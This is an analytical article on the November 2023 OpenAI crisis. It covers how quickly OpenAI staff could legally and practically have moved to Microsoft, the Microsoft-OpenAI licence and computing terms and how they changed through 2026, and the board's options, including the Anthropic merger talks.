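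Few of these offers could have covered OpenAI's whole staff, and Benioff's was aimed mainly at researchers. An OpenAI lawyer or recruiter had fewer choices and would have had more reason to rely on Microsoft's promise of a job for everyone. A well-known researcher could have gone almost anywhere, or joined a new company if Altman had decided to start one. The people Microsoft most wanted were therefore the least certain to join. Its main advantage over Salesforce was that many of them wanted to keep working with Altman and with each other.

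The directors were not convinced that the staff would go. The Irish Times reported on Monday night that the board was ready to test employees' willingness to quit. If it had, a large number would probably have left OpenAI. Altman was leaving, several senior researchers had already resigned, and each further departure would have made staying less attractive. But the departures would probably have been slower than "imminently" implies, since anyone with millions of dollars of equity had good reason to wait for Microsoft's terms in writing. Some of the most sought-after people would have gone elsewhere. There is no sound way to estimate from the 745 signatures how many people would have joined Microsoft.

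The settlement is another reason not to take the letter's wording literally. The signers had promised to leave unless every director resigned. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Hurd, one of the two people they had suggested for the board, was not appointed. Yet Altman wrote afterwards that "we didn't lose a single employee".

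## How quickly the staff could have moved

Even employees who were set on leaving OpenAI could not have resumed their work at Microsoft the next morning. They would have had to resign, sign a contract, and get a desk and a laptop, which would have taken days for most people and weeks for some. They would then have needed access to code and computers before restarting research they had left unfinished. Getting back to full speed would probably have taken months.

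### Resigning

OpenAI had its headquarters in San Francisco, and California law sets no minimum notice for quitting a job. Under section 2922 of the state's Labor Code, a job with no fixed term is "at will", which means either side can end it. An employee could have resigned by email and been free the same day.

OpenAI also could not have stopped its Californian staff from joining a competitor. Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. Its main exceptions concern owners who sell a business or leave a partnership. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) that even a narrow non-compete clause for an employee is void.

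California had just strengthened this rule with two laws, signed in the weeks before the crisis and in force from January 2024. The first added section 16600.5, which voids non-competes wherever and whenever people signed them and lets employees sue an employer that tries to enforce one. The second added section 16600.1, which makes it unlawful to put one in an employment contract. OpenAI's Californian staff did not need either law, because section 16600 already protected them. Staff in OpenAI's London office were less free to move, since British contracts usually require notice and British courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete.

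Executives also had to be more careful than researchers. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the California Supreme Court held that the president of a legal publisher had breached his duty to the company by secretly helping a rival recruit the company's staff while he was still president. A hostile board could have made the same argument against any senior manager who organised a move to Microsoft while still at OpenAI. The argument would have been weaker against Altman and Brockman, who had already left.

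### Contracts, equity and visas

Microsoft's new subsidiary would not have delayed anyone for long. *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*, an AFP report in Gulf News on Nadella's testimony, says Microsoft had established it by the morning after the firing. That is too early, because Brad Smith's message on Saturday night described papers still waiting for Monday. But Microsoft could have hired people itself and transferred them to the subsidiary later.

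Equity was the harder part of the contract. To match it, Microsoft would have had to find out what each person held at OpenAI, value it, and decide what to offer in its place. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, written that week as though the move had already happened, put key employees' stakes at more than $10 million each and guessed that Microsoft would replace them with its own shares, vesting over several years. According to AFP, the subsidiary would instead acquire the stakes of employees who followed Altman. Private companies usually restrict such transfers, so buying the stakes might have required OpenAI's consent.

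Anyone who resigned before these terms were in writing would have risked their vested equity as well as their unvested equity. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that, under OpenAI's exit papers, departing employees could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company dropped the exit terms. Still, an employee who had read those papers in November 2023 would have had a good reason to see a lawyer before resigning.

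Foreign staff had a different problem. How many of them depended on work visas is not public. Under the rules in 2023, the wait depended on the visa:

- Holders of an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, could start a new job as soon as the new employer had filed a petition, without waiting for approval. The employer first needed a certificate about pay and conditions from the Department of Labor, which takes about seven working days. The department also checks the tax number of an employer it does not know, so Microsoft would have done better to file in its own name than in the name of a subsidiary a few days old.
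- Holders of an O-1, for people of "extraordinary ability", had to wait until the government approved the new petition. The paid fast track took up to 15 days, after however long the lawyers needed to assemble the evidence.

People on either visa generally had up to 60 days after a job ended to find a new sponsor or leave the country. It would have been safer for them to resign after Microsoft had prepared their petitions than to join an immediate mass resignation, so some of the staff would have stayed on OpenAI's payroll for weeks after their colleagues had left. Applications for permanent residence, which are often tied to one employer, could have taken much longer to re-establish.

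Thanksgiving fell on Thursday 23 November, so if the talks had failed on Tuesday night, Microsoft would have had only one working day before a long weekend.

### Desks and laptops in San Francisco

By Tuesday Microsoft was preparing to receive OpenAI employees. Axios' *Microsoft prepares for influx of OpenAI employees* (2023) reported that Microsoft was setting up space in the San Francisco offices of LinkedIn, which it owns, a ten-minute drive from OpenAI's main building. It was also readying Macs and "training clusters", large groups of linked computers used to train AI models, and had lawyers and personnel staff ready to handle the hiring. CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Bay Area, confirmed most of this and added that Microsoft was preparing for "hundreds" of employees.

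Both reports rely on unnamed sources, who may well be the same person. Someone at Microsoft also had an obvious interest in making the threat look real while the board was still negotiating.

Axios wrote that Microsoft was "readying" laptops and CNBC that it was "preparing" them, which may just mean that it was setting aside machines from stock. Neither reported that it had ordered any. No published evidence shows that an OpenAI employee ever moved into Microsoft's offices. The preparations are still plausible, because a company of Microsoft's size can find several hundred desks and laptops in a few days. Offices and equipment were therefore unlikely to delay the move.

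### What the staff could not take with them

OpenAI's staff could have taken their general skills to Microsoft, but not OpenAI's trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and California law protect information that is valuable because competitors lack it, provided its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. At an AI company, that would include unreleased model weights, training code, the composition of training data and the results of failed experiments.

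Knowledge in people's heads is harder to classify. A researcher who has spent a year finding out which training methods fail cannot forget them when they change employers. Courts in some states will bar such a researcher from a rival job because they could not help using what they know, a theory called "inevitable disclosure". California rejects that theory, as Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI motion to dismiss granted* explains. A remembered secret can still be a secret in law, but OpenAI would have needed evidence that somebody had used it or was about to. Proving what a person remembered is much harder than producing a log of downloaded files.

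The size of a group departure is, by itself, little evidence that the new employer did anything wrong. Musk's xAI sued OpenAI after eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, two of them allegedly taking source code or other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI itself. She later dismissed an amended complaint, holding that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

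### Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI

Apple's current case against OpenAI is a better guide to the limit because it involves hundreds of people. Apple sued on 10 July 2026 over OpenAI's plans to make consumer devices. The defendants are OpenAI, its hardware chief Tang Tan, the engineer Chang Liu and io Products, a device start-up that OpenAI had bought. Tan and Liu both used to work at Apple.

Apple alleges in its complaint that Tan emailed himself company information before leaving, asked Apple employees to bring hardware components to their job interviews, and told recruits not to reveal where they were going so that they could stay at Apple as long as possible. It also alleges that Liu kept a work laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential files after he left (Shultz, 2026, *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*). Apple later said that at least 11 more former employees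 had kept or used its information, which it called "misappropriation at the organizational level" (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*).

OpenAI and both men deny the allegations. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, saying that 400 people had left Apple to join it and that Apple was trying to frighten others from following them. It argues that Apple encourages staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, and can then accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft (Inquisitr, *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, 2026). OpenAI also accuses a man who worked there for six months of sending more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts before he returned to Apple. Apple says it investigated and found no OpenAI information.

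Judge Edward Davila has not decided who is right. On 13 October he ordered OpenAI to hand over some evidence quickly, including the guides it used to interview Apple candidates for its hardware group. He refused a request for all its research on metal finishes, power management and batteries (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026)). The next day he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's secrets, but he called searching every device and repository that held them a "huge ask" (Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026)).

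OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information and to copy the devices of 14 employees for examination. The judge can enforce the agreement, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets* (2026). Apple's spokesperson has since said that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop", which is an overstatement, since those reports describe a voluntary agreement. The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027.

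Nobody has asked the court to send the 400 people back to Apple. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters in *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of a rival's employees is legal in California, but that taking and using confidential documents would be a problem. The 14 people whose devices OpenAI must copy are 3.5% of those who moved. If the same share of the 745 people who signed the employee letter had drawn suspicion, there would have been 26 suspects, few enough that Microsoft could have kept them away from sensitive work while its lawyers investigated.

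The comparison probably understates one difficulty of the 2023 move. Apple's employees left over a long period, and most had no reason to take anything. OpenAI's would have left within days, angry with the board and in the middle of projects they meant to continue, and people in that position tend to copy files in case they need them later. Microsoft would have had to tell them very firmly to bring nothing, and have them rewrite from scratch any code its licence did not cover.

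On the other hand, OpenAI would have been a weak plaintiff. It would have had few engineers left to identify what was missing, and it would have been suing Microsoft, which it depended on for computing. Lawsuits are also slow. Apple needed just over three months to get its interim agreement. Its earlier case against the chip start-up Rivos, filed in 2022, was settled only in 2024, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). A court can issue an emergency order within days, but that order would have covered only the use of particular files, which would have slowed the research without stopping the hiring.

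### How many would have stayed at Microsoft

People who join a company together do not necessarily stay. *Predictable Exodus* (2018), by the management scholar J. Daniel Kim, used US Census records that link workers to their employers. It compared people who joined a company because it had bought their high-tech start-up with similar people who were regular hires. In the first year, 33% of the acquired workers left, against 12% of the regular hires. Out of 745 people, about 246 would leave at the first rate and about 89 at the second.

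Kim attributes the difference to acquired workers not having chosen their new employer. Those most likely to leave seemed to prefer working at start-ups, and those who left often founded their own companies. OpenAI's staff would each have chosen to sign with Microsoft, which suggests a first-year departure rate closer to 12%. But they would have made that choice in a crisis, and many of them had not wanted to work at Microsoft. A first-year loss between Kim's two figures seems the most reasonable guess.

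Moving as a group should also have helped the staff work well once they arrived. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eli Lee and Ashish Nanda, 2008) found that star stock analysts who changed firms usually performed worse for years afterwards, but that those who moved with teammates showed no significant decline. The result applies only partly to OpenAI, because analysts do not need training clusters or a shared code base, but it supports the idea that OpenAI's researchers owed much of their productivity to working with each other.

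### Days to move, months to recover

At the time, SemiAnalysis published the only detailed estimate of the delay. It expected the team to start "exactly where they left off" if they could freely use OpenAI's data and training code. Without that access, it expected a delay of four to six months. If Altman had founded a start-up instead, it expected a delay of more than a year, mostly for lack of computing power. SemiAnalysis did not explain how it reached these figures, and it assumed that nearly all of the core team would move.

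The times below are estimates inferred from the evidence above, counted from the day the talks with the board failed. In the fast case, Microsoft's licence gives the team most of the code and data it needs. In the slow case, the team has to rebuild them, and OpenAI goes to court.

| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| First researchers employed and at a desk | 2 to 6 days | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Most of those willing to come employed by Microsoft | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
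| Serious experiments running again | 3 to 4 weeks | 3 months |
| Full working speed | 2 to 3 months | 6 to 9 months |

The estimates in the first two rows are fairly reliable, because they depend on contracts, visas and desks, which Microsoft handles routinely. The estimate in the last row could easily be wrong by months. Even the fast case is slower than SemiAnalysis expected, because some people would have gone elsewhere, others would have had to wait for visas, and everyone would have had to learn which of their old files they could lawfully open.

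Some of the lost time might not have mattered much. SemiAnalysis reported that one of OpenAI's next training supercomputers, an Arizona site with more than 75,000 GPUs (the chips used to train AI models), was not due until the middle of 2024. If the next large model needed that machine, the team could have taken three months to settle in at Microsoft and still been ready before the machine was finished.

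## What Microsoft already held and what would have stayed at OpenAI

How soon OpenAI's researchers could have resumed their work at Microsoft depended mainly on what Microsoft already had the right to use. In November 2023 Microsoft owned the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and it held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property (the legal rights in its models, code and methods). OpenAI still owned that property, along with the ChatGPT name and its customer accounts.

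The fullest published description of the contracts is in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which investigated whether Microsoft had taken control of OpenAI. At the companies' request, the regulator removed many confidential passages, including some details of Microsoft's rights.

### The licence terms of 2019, 2021 and 2023

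Microsoft and OpenAI signed their first development and licensing agreement in July 2019 and replaced it in March 2021 and again in January 2023. At first, Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising the partnership's technology. In 2020 it took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, and Musk complained that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The 2021 agreement allowed OpenAI to commercialise some of the technology too, although the CMA had to leave out how much. Without that change, OpenAI might have had no right to charge for ChatGPT two years later.

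The 2023 agreement was in force during the November crisis and was due to run until 2030. Microsoft's licence was exclusive, but OpenAI kept identical rights. Either company could therefore build products on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, while Google or Amazon could not get the same licence. Each company also paid the other a share of what it earned from the technology.

Microsoft also gained a way to learn how OpenAI worked. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out that the 2023 terms let Microsoft place 20 of its engineers at OpenAI during the first three years. Nadella acknowledged that this would make one in ten engineers at OpenAI a Microsoft employee, according to Luciano-Adams. That ratio implies about 200 engineers in all. No published evidence shows how many engineers Microsoft had placed there by November 2023.

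Such placements can transfer a good deal of knowledge. The US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, a rival AI developer. In its report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), one company called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical information. The agency withheld the company's name, so it may not have been Microsoft or OpenAI.

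In the same 2023 agreement, Microsoft gave up its right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board, which fired Altman ten months later. Microsoft had held that right under the 2019 and 2021 terms but never used it.

### The AGI exclusion

OpenAI kept the rights to any AGI for itself. Under this exclusion, Microsoft would have lost access to future models if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had built AGI, according to GeekWire.

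Luciano-Adams reported from the trial that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. This is probably a mistake or a loose description of a narrower change. The CMA found that the 2023 licence excluded AGI, and when the companies revised their terms in October 2025, OpenAI listed access to models built after AGI as new.

The directors could not easily have used the exclusion against Microsoft that weekend, because GPT-4 fell well short of what most people meant by AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 that a system would count as AGI only if it could generate about $100 billion in profits. Even if the board had validly declared AGI, Microsoft would have kept the models it already had.

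### What each company held in November 2023

The answers in the last column are judgements based on the published terms and on the assumption that Microsoft's licence covered a subsidiary such as Microsoft RAI Inc., as large companies' licences often do.

| Asset | Who held it | Microsoft's right | Could Microsoft have used it without OpenAI's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of existing models | OpenAI owned them; Microsoft had access | Exclusive licence | Yes, at least in products |
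| Code for running and adjusting models | OpenAI | Probably the same licence | Probably |
| Code for training new models | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training data | OpenAI, on Microsoft's servers | Unclear | Probably not all of it |
| Research knowledge | OpenAI's staff, with trade secrets belonging to OpenAI | Some disclosure by OpenAI; embedded engineers | In part |
| Computers | Microsoft | Ownership | Yes, once it had supplied what it owed OpenAI |
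| Customers | Each company had its own | Could sell products based on the same models | It could compete for OpenAI's customers but not take over their accounts |
| ChatGPT brand | OpenAI | None known | No |
| Ownership of the intellectual property | OpenAI | Licence only | No |

There is fairly good evidence that Microsoft already had rights to the model weights. SemiAnalysis wrote during the crisis that Microsoft had full legal rights and access to the weights of GPT-4, its fine-tuned versions and the image generator DALL-E 3. When OpenAI announced the October 2025 terms, it wrote that Microsoft "retains" its rights to model architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models (OpenAI, 2025), so Microsoft must have had those rights before then, most likely under the 2023 agreement.

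Microsoft's rights to the training code and training data are much less clear. Both were stored on Azure, but storing a customer's files does not give a cloud provider the right to open them. SemiAnalysis did not know whether Altman's new team could have used the code or data. Nadella seemed to think Microsoft could carry on regardless. He told Swisher in their interview that "we have the data, we have everything", but did not specify whether he meant the data used to train GPT-4 or only what Microsoft needed to run its products.

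An earlier agreement may also have restricted Microsoft's own work on AGI. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", which implies that it could not do so freely before. Neither company explained the restriction in its announcement, and it might not have applied in 2023 or to people Microsoft had newly hired. If it did apply, the licence might have let Microsoft sell GPT-4 for years, but Altman's team might have struggled to build the successors they were being hired to build. OpenAI would also have had a legal claim even if no one had copied its files.

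Microsoft would have found it easier to persuade OpenAI's customers to switch than to take them over from OpenAI. A business that used GPT-4 through OpenAI's API (the interface that connects other companies' software to a model) could have switched to the same model on Azure with fairly little work. ChatGPT's users were more attached to the product. In January 2023 ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, and OpenAI had turned away 50 million people for lack of capacity. Microsoft had its own chatbot, which it had renamed from Bing Chat to Copilot two days before the firing, but far fewer people knew that name.

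### OpenAI's dependence on Azure

After a mass departure, OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft, its only supplier of computing. The 2023 agreement required OpenAI to use Azure for its research, products and API, and to host all its models there. It also required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy time on them. In 2020, Microsoft had announced an earlier supercomputer that it said was built exclusively for OpenAI and was among the five largest publicly disclosed in the world.

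These duties bound Microsoft too. It could not lawfully have switched off OpenAI's machines on the Monday and handed them to Altman. SemiAnalysis thought Microsoft could probably have withheld or taken back "quite a bit" of the planned capacity, partly because Microsoft had been on course to deliver much more than the contract required. This was a guess, since SemiAnalysis did not quote the contracts, but Microsoft could plausibly have supplied OpenAI with only the required minimum and sent the rest to the new team. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft to buy more than 400,000 GPUs directly in 2024, so the new team would hardly have needed OpenAI's share.

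Microsoft and OpenAI were both short of computing power. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had diverted computing power from its own AI teams. He called the investment a "one-way door". If OpenAI's best researchers had moved to Microsoft, he would have had good commercial reasons to move the computing power there too.

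OpenAI gave the CMA two different accounts of this dependence. It first told the regulator that Microsoft could not materially influence it. In September 2024 it submitted a list of five critical inputs, with examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. The regulator redacted the names of the inputs, but it concluded separately that Microsoft could use its supply of computing to exert "a high degree of influence". By the time of the second account, OpenAI was trying to loosen Microsoft's exclusive rights, so it had a reason to stress its dependence. It had at least as strong a reason to play that dependence down in the first account.

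### "Below them, above them and around them"

Nadella told Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", referring to OpenAI. Molo read the remark back to him at the trial and suggested that it showed Microsoft's control over OpenAI. Nadella answered that he had been talking about the technology. According to Courthouse News, he said the worry that weekend had been whether customers would keep their confidence in the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had its position if OpenAI had imploded.

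The original interview mostly supports him. Right after the remark, he talked about optimising low-level code and building tools and infrastructure. The description was also accurate on that reading, since Microsoft's data centres were below OpenAI's models, its Copilot products were built on top of them, and its engineers worked alongside OpenAI's.

His explanation still supports much of Molo's point. A company that owns all of another company's computers and can sell the same models to the same customers has plenty of power over it even without a vote on its board, though it can't give orders.

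Nadella's claim to "have everything" is harder to defend. He testified in 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and outsourcing much of its core development. In an internal email in April 2022, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with most of the profit. The email is better evidence than his reassurances to customers in November 2023 because he wrote it for colleagues before the crisis.

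### Whether Microsoft had acquired OpenAI for nothing

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argued on the Monday that Microsoft had in effect acquired OpenAI for nothing. SemiAnalysis similarly described Microsoft as swallowing OpenAI's core team. The argument is quite strong. An AI company consists mainly of models, computers and people. Microsoft already had a licence to the models and owned the computers. If the people came too, it would have the working parts of OpenAI without buying any shares or asking the board's permission.

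OpenAI's staff had not joined Microsoft, and "nothing" is a poor description of the price, given Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion. Neither Thompson nor SemiAnalysis could have known that figure, though SemiAnalysis expected large pay packages.

A less obvious cost of hiring OpenAI's entire staff would have been the damage to Microsoft's existing investment. In return for its $13 billion, Microsoft could receive up to $92 billion from OpenAI's future profits, and that limit was to rise by 20% a year from 2025. Microsoft's board had seen these numbers in a memo from Brad Smith in January 2023. Nadella told the court that the return could just as well have been zero, but hiring the staff would have greatly reduced whatever return Microsoft could expect. Microsoft would have been paying $25 billion partly to replace a business whose profits it already had a claim on.

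Hiring OpenAI's staff would also have given Microsoft less than buying the company. A purchase would have included permanent ownership of GPT-4, ChatGPT and its subscribers, and the right to license the technology to anyone. Microsoft's existing licence expired in 2030. Microsoft would have had no claim to the ChatGPT name, and an embittered OpenAI would have had an incentive to scrutinise every clause of the licence.

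GPT-4 was losing value as rivals worked hard to match it after its release in March 2023, so the licence would have been worth most in the first year or two, while the new team was getting started. Microsoft did not need to own anything to use GPT-4 during that time. Thompson was therefore right that Microsoft could continue after OpenAI's collapse without anyone's consent, which was what it needed most. But he was wrong about the cost, and "acquired" overstates what Microsoft would have ended up with.

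### The OpenAI that would have remained

The remaining company would still have looked valuable. It would have owned the best language model in the world and the most famous AI product. GeekWire puts its 2023 revenue at $2 billion. The nonprofit board would still have controlled it, and Emmett Shear would have run it. Shear had said publicly that he wanted AI progress to slow down considerably.

The remaining OpenAI staff would have struggled to run ChatGPT. Around 20 to 25 employees had not signed the letter, and perhaps some of the signers would have stayed once they saw Microsoft's terms. A few dozen people might have kept a finished model online for a while, especially with Microsoft maintaining the servers, but they could not also have supported customers, handled security problems and trained a new model.

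OpenAI would also have struggled to find a new partner. The obvious candidates were Google and Amazon, but Microsoft's exclusive licence prevented OpenAI from offering them the same rights to its technology, and OpenAI could not move to their data centres without Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft could probably also have vetoed a merger, if the approval rights in OpenAI's 2019 memo had survived into the 2023 agreement.

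OpenAI would still have earned some money from Microsoft's sales of its models, even if nobody remained to improve them, because revenue sharing ran in both directions. OpenAI also had to disclose certain technology to Microsoft, so any discovery by the researchers who stayed might have gone to Microsoft. The published terms do not show whether Microsoft had to disclose technology to OpenAI in return.

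OpenAI would most likely have become a small organisation relying on subscriptions and licence income while its models became outdated. A board that wanted slower AI development might have found that acceptable for OpenAI itself. It could have spent the income on safety research or hired a new team over several years. Meanwhile, the former staff would have been building the next models at Microsoft.

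### How the terms have changed since

Most of the 2023 arrangement has ended. Microsoft first relaxed its control over OpenAI's computing supply in January 2025, when it replaced its exclusive right to provide new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity with other suppliers, which allowed it to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with the investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the investment fund MGX. The venture's initial planned spending was $100 billion.

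Larger changes followed in October 2025 and April 2026.

| | November 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive, to 2030 | Exclusive until AGI; runs to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Effect of AGI | Declaration by OpenAI's board would end access to future models | Independent panel must verify it; Microsoft keeps access to later models | No stated effect on this licence or on revenue payments |
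| OpenAI's source of computing | Microsoft only | Any supplier, with no right of first refusal | Any supplier; Microsoft is the "primary cloud partner" |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Azure only | API on Azure only; some joint products on any cloud | Any cloud, normally starting with Azure |

In their October 2025 agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI addressed the status of OpenAI's research, which had been so unclear in 2023. They defined "research" as the confidential methods used to develop models, and included models meant only for internal use. Microsoft's rights to this research last until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever comes first. Its use of OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI is subject to limits on computing power, which OpenAI described as far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

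OpenAI also promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, although it was now free to leave Microsoft's cloud. Six days after the deal closed, it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business.

The remaining exclusivity ended a few months later. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, and published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that nothing had changed between the two companies (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and Azure was still the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory from one request to the next. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced that they had dropped both terms.

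According to Microsoft (2026), the April amendment lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap. GeekWire, citing The Information, reports that the cap is $38 billion.

Those payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a declaration of AGI would not end them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the AGI clause through successive company statements, ending with the April amendment. One part of the clause may survive, because Microsoft's announcement does not mention the research rights, which under the October terms end early if the panel verifies AGI.

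A mass departure to Microsoft today would leave behind a much stronger OpenAI than it would have in 2023. OpenAI could license its models to Microsoft's competitors and run them on Amazon's computers. Microsoft's licence has been extended by two years and no longer depends on what OpenAI's board declares.

The looser terms have been lucrative for Microsoft so far. Quartz reported that Michael Wetter, in recorded testimony that jurors heard in May 2026, said Microsoft had collected roughly $9.5 billion in total revenue through OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026 alone, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

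## How the offer changed the board's choices

OpenAI's directors could legally have refused to take Altman back for as long as they liked. Neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote on the board. But the directors could not run an AI company without people to build its models, and from Sunday night those people could move to Microsoft together.

### The board's four options

The four directors who had fired Altman could keep OpenAI going under a new chief executive, merge it with a competitor, take Altman back, or let the company fail.

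The directors clearly preferred a new chief executive. On Sunday, as they replaced Murati with Shear, they told employees in a memo that firing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". The memo appears in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026). In December, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that they had fired him to "strengthen OpenAI", according to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. She also wrote on X that they had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

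This plan would work only if the staff were willing to work for Shear. By then Murati, the directors' first choice to lead the company, wanted Altman back, and so did OpenAI's investors, led by Thrive Capital.

Taking Altman back would have kept the staff, but it would also have brought back the problem the directors had tried to solve by firing him. Toner said in 2024 that all four had stopped believing what he told them (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). A part-time board depends on its chief executive for most of what it knows about the company, and one who had just survived being fired would have been even harder to supervise.

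### The talks with Anthropic

The directors also spoke to Anthropic, which Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees had founded. Sutskever said in his deposition that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He thought this was on Saturday, though it might have been Sunday. The directors then held a call with both Amodeis and at least one of their colleagues. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. The Information noted that a deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

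Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. When the deposition came out, Toner wrote in a public post, "This part is false." Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* reproduced the post, in which she denied setting up the call and disagreed that any other director had supported a merger.

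Sutskever and Toner disagree about less than her post suggests. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Toner accepted in her deposition that the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive. She called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). A director who asked serious questions about a merger could easily have seemed supportive to Sutskever, who strongly opposed it.

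A merger with Anthropic was probably never realistic. Sutskever did not know what the practical obstacles were, but Microsoft was likely one of them. It held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and probably a veto over mergers, and its competitors Google and Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic. A merger also would not have calmed the staff, because people who were ready to resign over Altman's firing were unlikely to stay and work for the head of a rival company.

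### Whether letting OpenAI fail could serve its mission

Fried and Reiter recount that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director, Toner by Sutskever's account, replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission", an answer the staff complained of in their letter. Toner defended the same idea to the Wall Street Journal. She also told the newspaper that a lawyer for the company had warned her that she would breach her fiduciary duties (her legal duties as a director) if she did not resign immediately, which she called an intimidation tactic.

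Toner's position had a reasonable legal basis. The mission concerned AGI's effect on humanity and did not require OpenAI to survive. OpenAI had warned every investor in the capped-profit company that they might lose all their money and that its duty to the mission came before profit. If the directors had believed that OpenAI was becoming dangerous and that nobody could supervise it, they could have argued for closing it.

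But the directors had made no such finding about OpenAI in November 2023. Their complaint was that they could not trust Altman, which was a much stronger reason to replace him than to lose the rest of the company. Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would fit the mission, but that his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'". The legal point remains unsettled, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) called it an "open question".

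The argument for closing the company because its work was dangerous also assumed that the work would then stop or at least slow down.

### What Microsoft's offer did

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. She said it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, which gave Altman more power to demand his job back, as Luciano-Adams reported.

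The offer made a mass departure more likely because the staff no longer had to look for jobs separately or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company.

The offer also changed what a mass departure would lead to. If the staff had scattered among a dozen employers, OpenAI's research would have been interrupted for a long time. At Microsoft, they could have continued it with a licence to OpenAI's existing models and an enormous supply of computers. But they would have answered to a company whose directors owed their duties to shareholders, and the nonprofit's board would have had no control over the work.

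In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. Microsoft improved Altman's outside option and made the board's much worse, without having to threaten anyone. McCauley recalled a conversation in which Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, an excerpt from CNBC's coverage. The directors did not think that was the right move. Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's return, which is consistent with McCauley's account because he could make his wishes clear without demanding anything.

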